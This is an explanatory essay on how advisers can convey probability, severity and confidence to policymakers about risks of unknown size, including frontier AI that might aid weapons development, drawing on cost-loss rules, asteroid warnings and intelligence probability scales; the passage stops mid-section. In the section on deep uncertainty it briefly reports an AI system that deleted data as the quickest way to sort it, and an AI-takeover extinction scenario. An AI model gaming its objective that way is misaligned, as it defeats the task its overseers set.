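# Communicating technological risks of unknown severity to policymakers

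## What makes the severity of a new technology's risk hard to state

Communicating technological risk to policymakers means telling a government how likely a technology is to cause serious harm, how large that harm could be, and how good the evidence is. This is hardest when nobody yet knows how large the danger is. Health agencies, food inspectors and volcanologists have long done this work, and governments now ask the same of experts on artificial intelligence (AI). An adviser can fail by alarming a government over nothing or by letting it believe it is safe when it is not.

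In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The companies released them with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. Suppose a science adviser has an hour to brief a minister on one of these models in the week it comes out. As far as she knows, the model has not helped anyone build a weapon, but it might, and a successful attack could kill a great many people.

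A minister who is told that testers "could not exclude" a risk still does not know how worried to be. The phrase describes the state of the evidence without giving a probability or a number of deaths, so a tester could truthfully use it for a chance of one in ten or one in ten million. Even with good instructions from a model, an attacker may fail because they cannot get the materials, and Bengio and colleagues judge it difficult to assess how much this barrier still holds people back.

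Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines a similar meeting, in which scientists tell the head of a US agency that a new technology could do enormous harm. Most researchers in the field think it is dangerous, but none can quantify the risk with any precision. Tokson, a law professor, asks whether the agency should regulate. An earlier question is what exactly the scientists should have told the agency head.

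The models in the minister's briefing are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. General-purpose systems can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because developers release stronger systems over time, last year's assessment of frontier AI may describe systems that are no longer at the frontier.

### Probability, severity and confidence

Probability is how likely a stated harm is within a stated period, so "a 1% risk from AI" is incomplete until the adviser says what would happen and by when. Severity is how much harm follows if the event happens, measured in deaths, money or whatever unit matters to the decision. Confidence is how good the evidence behind an estimate is. An actuary with forty years of claims data and a talk-show guest could both estimate a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the actuary would have better evidence for it.

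Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected loss, which is the average harm per period over many repetitions. This number is useful, but it omits a lot of information. The figures below are invented.

| Risk | Probability within a year | Severity (deaths) | Expected loss (deaths per year) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Contamination of a common food | 1 in 2 | 20 | 10 | High: decades of outbreak records |
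| B. Failure of a large dam | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | High: inspections and a long record of similar dams |
| C. Misuse of a new technology | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Low: the judgement of a few experts |

The three risks have the same expected loss, but they pose different problems for a minister. A kills a few people roughly every other year, which an ordinary health service can handle. B kills nobody in almost every year, but when it does happen, it overwhelms every hospital in the region. C's figures are identical to B's, but B's will probably stay the same next year, while one good experiment could change C's by a factor of a hundred.

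Low confidence can also change the expected loss. If 1 in 1,000 is the average of all the probabilities the adviser thinks possible, the expected loss is still 10 deaths. But often such a figure is the middle of a range. Suppose she gives equal weight to 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The middle value is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 1 in 30, which raises the expected loss from 10 deaths to about 337. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 in 10 estimate. An adviser who reports only the middle value, even accurately, understates the expected loss more than thirtyfold.

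The term "biological attack" covers both an event that makes three people ill and one that starts a pandemic, and the first is presumably far more likely. An adviser therefore has to choose a level of harm, such as more than 1,000 deaths, before she can estimate the probability of an attack. Choosing a different level would change the probability she gives a minister.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

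Some uncertainty comes from chance variation, which no amount of study can remove. A person who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so study can reduce it. For example, a gambler might at first offer even odds on both a coin known to be fair and a coin that may be bent. If the suspect coin then landed heads in 90 of 100 tosses, she would change her odds on it because she would have learned that it is probably bent.

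The minister's briefing contains both kinds of uncertainty. It is partly a matter of chance whether someone with the will and the means to attack appears this year. But whether the model can help a novice past the steps where novices usually fail is a fact about the model and the laboratory work, and a careful trial could largely settle it. This distinction matters because a government can pay to reduce its ignorance but can only prepare for chance events.

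In deep uncertainty, a worse state, experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, the model that connects causes to outcomes, or the probabilities. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies are in this state because they present less a "risk" than an uncertainty in which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact. European meat inspection, which Fry also describes, is near the opposite extreme, because inspectors know whom they are protecting and can test for the bacteria that cause the harm, such as *Salmonella*.

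Tokson thinks people give up on estimation too early. *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical commentary on AI, holds that human extinction through AI would be so unlike any earlier event that history offers no guide. Tokson replies that the scenario can be broken into three parts, each with some precedent. The first is that someone builds AI more capable than humans, and AI already beats people at chess and Go. The second is that this AI fails to share human goals, and one system trained to sort data quickly found that deleting the data was quickest. The third is that the AI then displaces humans as the less capable species, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. Tokson would estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates to get a probability for the whole scenario.

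Tokson's method of multiplying three probabilities is arithmetically sound if each estimate assumes the earlier steps have already happened. But it does little about deep uncertainty. If informed people put each probability anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product ranges from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also grants that the precedents are imperfect. The better argument for his method is probably that it lets a minister see where experts disagree, which a single disputed number does not.

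### Why new technologies are the hard case

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that many of a new technology's effects, including its risks, come about through flows of material and energy that scientists already understand. For example, a new type of engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what the exhaust contains. The article finds risk management harder where the causal mechanism is new, where the harm depends heavily on how people and politics respond, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI fits at least the last two descriptions.

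New technologies have few comparable past events, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. A technology with a constant 63% yearly probability of disaster would still go three years without one about one time in twenty. Ruling out a yearly probability above 1 in 1,000 by the same one-in-twenty standard would take roughly 3,000 disaster-free years. An industry with 300 near-identical plants accumulates 3,000 plant-years in a decade, and its engineers learn from small failures during that time. Nuclear power and civil aviation gained much of their knowledge this way, because their systems were stable and standardised. After a major redesign, the earlier record only partly applies.

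Developers constantly redesign frontier AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, by the end of a year-long assessment, leading systems can complete tasks three to eight times as long as they could at the start. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Rules also become outdated. Some impose duties based on how much computing power was used to train a model, but developers have since made large gains by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers.

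The severity of an AI model's risks is also hard to state because developers keep much of the evidence to themselves. They know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did in internal tests. Some of their reasons for withholding this are good, such as keeping the model secure and protecting intellectual property. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, since a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the companies also run internal systems more capable than any they sell. Some laws require disclosures. Even so, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts primarily receive the test data that developers choose to share, whereas drugs and aircraft undergo standardised independent assessment.

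An adviser who relies on a company's document about its own technology sees only the results the company chose to include. Even if every figure is correct, she cannot tell which tests the company ran but left out, or never ran. She should therefore be less confident about the risk than if the same figures had come from an independent laboratory, and she should tell the minister why.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

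In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that early in a technology's life, when society can still control it, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it had no way to foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was visible, whole industries and cities depended on cars.

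Read strictly, the dilemma implies that no society ever controls a technology in time, which is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives counterexamples from the following decades. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road, then belatedly made manufacturers clean them up. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of his dilemma, has done far less harm than its critics feared. The article reports no projected radiation deaths from Three Mile Island, and about 35 early deaths and 4,000 projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl. These examples are fair, but designers gave reactors many layers of protection partly because so many people dreaded an accident, so the record cannot show how the industry would have fared with less fear. Late regulation also works only when harm builds gradually and can be reversed, a condition the article itself places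 on its success stories.

Collingridge proposed several remedies, including corrigibility, which means preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct once they discover a mistake. Genus and Stirling find that later writers have taken up corrigibility but undervalue his other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open so as not to depend on one. To apply corrigibility, an adviser needs to tell the minister how hard a decision would be to undo, as well as how bad the harm could be. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that it runs only on its own servers, but it can never recall the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, once it has published them.

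AI policy has a problem closely related to Collingridge's, called the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a choice between two errors. Policymakers who act early on limited evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. The UN panel's July 2026 version emphasizes that governments need evidence to make consequential decisions, but that by the time it exists, it may be too late to make them. The panel lists ways to get evidence sooner, such as harder tests, monitoring after release and incident reports, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

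The two dilemmas differ slightly. Collingridge worried about entrenched technology, and Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can become entrenched too, which gives opponents of early action a real argument. In Collingridge's dilemma, waiting mostly makes control expensive, while in the evidence dilemma the consequences of waiting include the harm itself. When a warning is due depends on how the error of acting too early weighs against the error of waiting too long in a given case.

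Waiting also biases decisions toward optimism. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters made about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and fishing more is profitable, so political pressure favors optimistic estimates year after year until the stock is overfished. The same could easily happen with a profitable technology whose risks are of unknown severity. If an adviser tells a minister that the severity is unknown, someone else will soon assure the minister that the technology is fine.

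### Who the policymakers are

"Policymakers" covers people with different powers. Ministers set priorities, propose laws and spending, negotiate with other governments and, in many countries, hold emergency powers. Legislators pass laws and budgets and can summon witnesses. In the European Union's AI Act, legislators themselves sorted uses of AI into classes, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses the law leaves unregulated. Regulators work within powers set by statute. They write detailed standards, inspect, license, fine and sometimes order a product off the market. Officials rarely decide in their own name, but they commission evidence, draft options and choose what the minister sees.

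A warning that is useful to one policymaker may be useless to another. A legislator can act on "companies should have to report these test results", but a regulator without the statutory power to require reporting cannot. Fry cites Julia Black and Robert Baldwin's list of what any risk-based regulator must do: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. Scientists can supply most of the assessment. How much risk is tolerable is a political judgement, and an adviser who includes it in the estimate is making a decision that belongs to the minister.

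Members of the public mostly need to know whether a danger affects them and what to do about it, such as boiling their water, leaving the valley or avoiding a product. Policymakers choose on behalf of other people and have to defend the choice afterwards, in parliament or in court. They compare the risk with others that compete for the same money, so they need comparable numbers. Unlike a household, they can also pay for better evidence. The most useful part of a briefing for them may be an explanation of which finding would change the estimate, what it would cost to get, and whether it could arrive before the decision is due.

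Few governments can check such a briefing themselves. The UN panel reports that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. The minister will therefore often take both the adviser's numbers and her confidence on trust.

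## When the evidence justifies a warning

An adviser should aim for calibrated alarm, which is concern expressed as strongly as the probability, severity and evidence warrant, and no more. She would usually warn too late if she waited until she was sure of a danger, but she would be warning constantly if she raised every danger she could not rule out.

Statistical calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if harm follows one in ten of the times she says "10%", which can only be judged over many forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If 2% of new technologies cause serious harm, a forecaster who says "2%" about every one of them is perfectly calibrated but gives the minister no idea which to worry about. An adviser can also attach the wrong amount of concern to the right number, for instance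 by telling a minister to relax because there is only a 1% chance of losing a city this year.

That adviser probably sounded calm and professional. But listeners take part of a message from its tone, so a flat delivery of a grave estimate understates it, just as an urgent delivery of a trivial one overstates it. Nor can an adviser find the right level of concern halfway between people who call a technology harmless and people who expect a catastrophe. Either camp could move the midpoint by exaggerating, with no change in the evidence. (Averaging the probability estimates of several informed experts is a different procedure, and often a sensible one.)

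Whether an adviser's alarm was justified depends on what she knew at the time, not on the outcome alone. On 3 February 1975, groundwater changes, suspected foreshocks and snakes emerging from hibernation prompted the evacuation of the Chinese city of Haicheng. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck the next day, killing about 2,000 of more than a million people. Matthews (2025), in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, attributes the successful evacuation, which followed several false alarms, to gut feeling, local action and luck. The following year, an earthquake with no such warning signs hit Tangshan and killed at least 240,000 people. The Haicheng evacuation saved many lives, but the earthquake that followed does not show that the snakes were good evidence.

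### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for when a forecast justifies protective action. Acting costs C whether or not the harm occurs, and not acting leads to a loss of L if it does. If the probability of harm is p, the average loss from not acting is p × L. If acting prevents the whole loss, it is cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C/L.

Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. An honest boy who did this could be wrong up to nine times in ten. The villagers in the fable stopped coming when about two thirds of the alarms had been false, which was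 too soon given these figures.

Protective action rarely prevents the whole loss. If e is the share of the loss that it averts, acting is worth its cost when

p × e × L > C.

The threshold for p is now C/(e × L). If the villagers could save only half the sheep, the boy should wait until the chance of a wolf reaches 20%. So a weak remedy needs stronger evidence than a good one at the same price. If the adviser knows of no remedy, e is zero and no amount of danger justifies spending on protection, though the danger may well justify paying someone to look for a remedy.

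A low threshold for warning can reduce losses even when most alerts are false. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) simulated ten million Californian earthquakes and an ideal alert system, which had each earthquake's size and location immediately but could not predict exactly how hard the ground would shake at a given spot. For a user whose damage costs 100 times as much as protective action, acting only when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely cut losses by only 28%, because most damaging shaking came without an alert. Lowering the threshold to 5% cut losses by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were false. At a 90% threshold, the user would have had hardly any false alerts but missed 98% of the damaging earthquakes.

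Unlike real people, the simulated users respond to every alert, and they can all protect themselves easily. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, whereas Minson and colleagues put the cost of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor at more than $250 million. Given the same forecast, a schoolteacher could be right to act and a reactor operator right to keep the reactor running.

### A small chance of a very large loss

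With a new technology, an adviser is often as uncertain about the size of the loss as about its probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious incident. If one happens, there is a 90% chance that the loss would be $10 billion and a 10% chance that it would be $1,000 billion. A safety measure would cost $2 billion and halve the loss in either case.

With the median loss of 10, the rule gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25, an eighth of the measure's cost, so the government would wait. With the mean loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109, it gives about 2.7, more than the cost, so the government should act. The mean is the right figure for losses, as it was earlier for probabilities, because the median would still be 10 if the larger loss were a million.

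This conclusion could easily change. The measure is worth its cost only if the mean loss is above 80, which requires the chance of the larger loss to be above about 7%. An adviser who cannot say whether that chance is 5% or 10% cannot tell the minister whether the measure is worth its cost, but she can tell him that the decision depends on that chance.

The same gap between median and mean appears wherever a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme outcomes account for most of the total. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) give an example in which half of all outcomes fall below 13% of the mean. They consider pandemic deaths a more extreme case because the historical data fit a curve with an infinite mean, so averaging past pandemics gives no usable forecast. The true mean must be finite, since deaths cannot exceed the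 world's population, but it depends almost entirely on events nobody has seen. For such risks, the cost-loss rule can still show which assumptions favour action, but it cannot give a reliable figure.

A rule based on averages needs further justification when a decision is made only once. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, offer the same rule to users of weather forecasts, who can check after a season whether following it saved them money. A minister deciding about an AI model cannot make that check, but she faces many unrelated risks over the years, and a government that applied the rule to all of them would be better off on average. This argument fails when a loss is so large that no later savings could make up for it. In that case, the usual response is to pay more for protection than the rule allows.

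### Why justified alarms are usually false

When serious harm is rare, even a good test mostly raises false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new technologies (2%) would cause serious harm. A test that detects 90% of the harmful ones flags 18 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 980 harmless ones, it raises 98 false alarms. Of the 116 alarms, 18 are true, or about 16%.

An alarm from this test is still useful. It raises the probability of harm from 2% to 16%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2%. Under the cost-loss rule, a minister who could prevent the whole loss by spending a tenth of that amount should act on every alarm, even though about five in six will be false.

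Matthews gives a rule of thumb from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that an alarm is more likely to be wrong than right if the base rate (here 2%) is lower than both the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed cases. Catching more of the harmful technologies would barely change this, since only 17% of alarms would be right even if the test caught all 20. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of true alarms to about 65%. An adviser can use the same method but not these numbers, because nobody knows the real base rate for new technologies or the error rates of the experts who assess them.

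Trained people often get such problems wrong when the figures are given as percentages. *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (Institute of Medicine, 2013) describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and colleagues asked physicians to interpret a screening test for bowel cancer. One in 24 got the answer right from percentages, compared with 16 in 24 from counts such as 30 in 10,000 people. An adviser who expects most of her alarms to be false should probably show the minister the figures as counts before the first alarm, because afterwards they will sound like an excuse.

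Scoring advisers by how often they are right makes the problem worse. In 1884 the American meteorologist John Finley published 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur, and 96.6% were correct. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research body CAWCR, a critic pointed out that saying "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. Always saying "no tornado" would have missed all 51, but an agency that promoted its forecasters on accuracy alone would have had to prefer it.

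### Separate thresholds for telling and for acting

Banning a product may destroy an industry, but warning a minister about a danger takes only an hour of her time. Each response therefore needs its own evidence threshold, and the one for a warning should be far lower.

SMPAG, a group of space agencies that plans responses to asteroids, has published thresholds for when to warn and when to prepare. *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) recommends a warning for any object wider than 10 metres with an impact probability above 1%. It recommends starting preparations on the ground only when the probability exceeds 10%, because planners first need to know roughly which places lie in the path, and only for objects wider than 20 metres that could strike within 20 years. Planning for a space mission should start at 1%, but only for objects wider than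 50 metres, and up to 50 years ahead because such missions take a long time. SMPAG admits that the 1% threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarmism and warning too late.

The first real test was asteroid 2024 YR4, which was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links the world's observatories, issued a warning in late January 2025, when the probability of an impact in December 2032 was just above 1%. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the probability reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% five days later. Meanwhile, the Global Challenges Foundation reports, the mission planners had met, decided it was too early to plan a specific mission, and continued monitoring.

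The calculations were sound even though the estimated risk rose before it fell. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that new observations shrink the region where the asteroid might be. At first the Earth takes up a growing share of that region, so the estimated risk rises. Usually the region then moves off the Earth altogether, and the estimate falls. The warning was a false alarm, in that the harm will not occur, but it was justified. A 3% chance that a city would be destroyed was worth some telescope time, and the agencies had not spent money on an unnecessary spacecraft.

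Even inexpensive warnings have a drawback, because an audience that has heard too many may stop responding. Roulston and Smith show that the best threshold for warning is then higher. But the asteroid case shows how much a government gains by learning more before it commits itself. The earlier example can be used to calculate that gain. Suppose that a study will reveal, halfway through the period at risk, whether the loss would be 10 or 1,000, that the incident is equally likely at any time, that the measure's cost of 2 is spread evenly over the period, and that the study costs little.

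| What the government does | Average gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Commits to the measure for the whole period | 0.7 |
| Waits for the study and acts only if the loss would be large | 1.15 |
| Acts at once and stops if the loss would be small | 1.5 |

On these figures, acting at once loses less than waiting. It wastes half the measure's cost in nine cases out of ten, while waiting gives up half the protection in the one case where protection is worth most. Being able to stop the measure is worth about 0.8, or two fifths of its cost. A government should therefore pay somewhat more for a measure it can reverse, such as a temporary limit on who may use a model, and be wary of one that officials would find hard to repeal.

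Still, waiting for better data is not a good policy in general. Taleb and colleagues use the term "delay fallacy" for the argument that nobody should decide now because more will be known later. When a risk has fat tails, more ordinary observations may add little, because the extreme events matter most and they arrive too late to help. The asteroid was an easy case because telescopes measured exactly what was in doubt and the possible impact was nearly eight years away. A government would learn far less about the risk of a new AI model from a year without incidents.

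### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a minister weighs risks by multiplying probability by loss, someone who describes a large enough catastrophe can make it outweigh every other issue, even if its probability is minute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with "Pascal's Mugging", a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Pascal does not believe the promise, but he cannot give it a probability small enough to offset the reward.

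The objection is weaker when the adviser counts only people now alive. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all eight billion has an expected loss of eight deaths a year, fewer than a modest food-poisoning problem causes. It becomes stronger if she also counts people who might otherwise be born. If there could be a million billion of them, the same chance outweighs a million certain deaths. How much future people should count is a moral question, and the adviser should at least tell the minister when her advice depends on the answer.

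The e in the rule excludes many of the remaining cases. Someone who invents a threat can name any loss he likes, but he also has to show that paying him would reduce it. If a danger is wholly speculative, someone can usually tell an equally speculative story in which the precaution causes it, and nobody has evidence to choose between the two. Astronomers in the asteroid network, by contrast, could specify which observations would raise or lower their estimate and then make them.

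A blunter answer is to ignore every probability below some cut-off. This is practical but can give odd results. A hundred separate hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 1,100, would all fall below a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, although together they carry a risk of about 9%. Read literally, the asteroid criteria would trigger a warning for an object eleven metres wide with a 1.1% chance of impact but not for one ten kilometres wide with a 0.9% chance, although astronomers would surely speak up about the larger one anyway. A cut-off is best used to save attention, with an exception for the largest losses.

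Few people who warn about AI rely on a probability as small as one in a billion. According to Tokson, most AI experts in one survey gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or something equivalent. Multiplying a 10% probability by a large loss involves no paradox. The experts' answers are guesses, though, and may be badly wrong. If so, critics should challenge the probability estimate.

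### The precautionary principle and the risks of precaution

Many laws and treaties deal with uncertain harm through the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. This form does not specify how much to do. The cost-loss rule is one way to decide what "cost-effective" means.

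Strong forms of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, places that burden on those who propose a risky activity rather than on the public. Taken literally, this would keep a technology off the market until its makers had shown it to be safe.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is self-defeating, because precaution has risks of its own. A regulator who holds back a drug until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids such risks forbids every option. Sunstein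 thinks people miss this because they look only at the danger that frightens them.

Sunstein is right about the principle as a general rule, and the simplest reply is to count the harms on both sides, so that C includes the patients who go without the drug. Another reply is to reserve strong precaution for catastrophes, and Sunstein allows something like this. Tokson defends a version for AI called maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, provided the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. Maximin is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it gives no guidance if the worst outcome is equally bad either way, for example if a ban on AI prevented the discovery of a drug that would have stopped a pandemic. Tokson concedes that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers judged that the lost benefits outweighed the harms.

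Taleb and colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes a risk that could multiply and threaten whole societies, and they leave other risks to ordinary methods. Car accidents are not contagious, so the harm in a bad year stays within bounds, whereas infections with a new virus can double every few days. An AI model that might help someone start a pandemic would therefore need evidence of no harm, but a biased hiring tool would not. Nobody can show that something is harmless in every circumstance, so the requirement amounts to a ban unless the regulator says in advance which tests would be enough.

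The economist Charles Jones (2025) has estimated how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In one model, AI brings very fast economic growth and a one-time chance of killing everyone. If an extra dollar loses its value only slowly as people get richer, they should accept a chance as high as 33%. Under stronger and more usual assumptions about risk aversion, the figure drops to 2% or less, because rich people gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even cautious people would accept about 25%, because the lower risk of dying from disease would offset the risk of being killed by AI. The assumed growth and cures are speculative.

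The same economist favours very large spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Stanford's business school reports that his modelling supports spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). The value of a life used here comes from small risks to individuals and may not apply to a risk that everyone dies at once. Still, it is consistent to accept a large gamble when the only alternative is to forgo the technology, and to pay a great deal to make the gamble smaller. An adviser who recommends precaution therefore has to name the measure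 before anyone can judge what would be lost. A ban on development would give up any cures, while testing and safety research would mostly cost money.

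## Stating probability, severity and confidence in words, numbers and levels

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department planner asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

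The board members had agreed on a phrase while holding different views of the danger, and nobody noticed until an outsider asked. Any group of experts drafting a joint warning can make the same mistake, because wording that everyone will sign is often wording that each of them can interpret differently.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned odds to five phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They had first tried eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. Kent wanted to keep the word "possible", without an adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave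 language a bogus precision, and he gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land about a thousand Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, and later said the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled reading it that way. But the commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed it. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs that April, collapsed within days.

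These recollections may be unreliable. The officer gave his figure some fifteen years later, and *Review War and Chance*, published by the CIA, objects that policymakers remember their own history in ways that favor them. But people with no past decisions to defend interpret the phrase just as loosely. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what probability a "fair chance" implied, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, twice what the Chiefs had apparently meant.

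Even with a numerical probability, readers of the memorandum would have needed to know the conditions and evidence behind it. The Chiefs also wrote that the supply arrangements were "marginal at best", that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on second- and third-hand reports, and that without a popular uprising or reinforcements the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The chance of success therefore depended mostly on an uprising, which they could not predict. They had also assessed a landing near the city of Trinidad, and the administration later moved it, so the 30% estimate was for a different operation.

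### Three official scales

Several institutions now do what Kent proposed. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203, requires all US intelligence agencies to use one set of terms. British agencies use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments, has its own scale.

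| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence (PHIA) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1%; extremely unlikely: 0–5% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
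| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | More likely than not: above 50%; likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Extremely likely: 95–100%; virtually certain: 99–100% |

The scales define the same words differently. An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose, so "likely" includes everything from 66% upwards, whereas "likely" on the British scale excludes 90%. The British scale also has gaps, so it has no word for a 22% chance. A minister who reads both climate and intelligence reports has to interpret the same words differently in each, and may not know that the scales differ.

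The lowest categories in the table are too broad for rare catastrophes. A British analyst would call both a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance "remote", although the first justifies 40,000 times as much spending for the same loss. The American scale starts at 1%. These scales suit questions such as whether a government will fall, where most of the interesting answers lie between 10% and 90%. An adviser who thinks a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster this year needs to state the number, because no word on any of the scales distinguishes it from 1 in 100,000.

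Even when a word matches the right probability range, it can bias readers. Kent noticed that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something important, and correctly calls it "improbable", will sound more dismissive than he intends. The word draws attention to the 70% chance that the event won't happen. Writing "there is a 30% chance of an attack" avoids this.

The AI testers' phrase in the minister's briefing, "cannot rule out", has an official meaning only in US intelligence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reprints a note on such terms from a 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq. According to the note, analysts use "cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences make it worth mentioning, and "may be" when they cannot assess the likelihood at all. A minister who knows this usage could think an AI company's "cannot rule out" means the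 danger is remote, when the testers mean only that their tests did not settle the question, so she should ask which meaning they intend.

### Why likelihood and confidence are separate

The IPCC asks its authors to rate their confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Authors add a likelihood only if they can quantify it, and normally only when confidence is at least high. Earlier guidance also defined confidence numerically, with "high confidence" meaning about an eight in ten chance of being correct. That made it nearly a second likelihood scale, and guidance issued in 2010 dropped the numbers.

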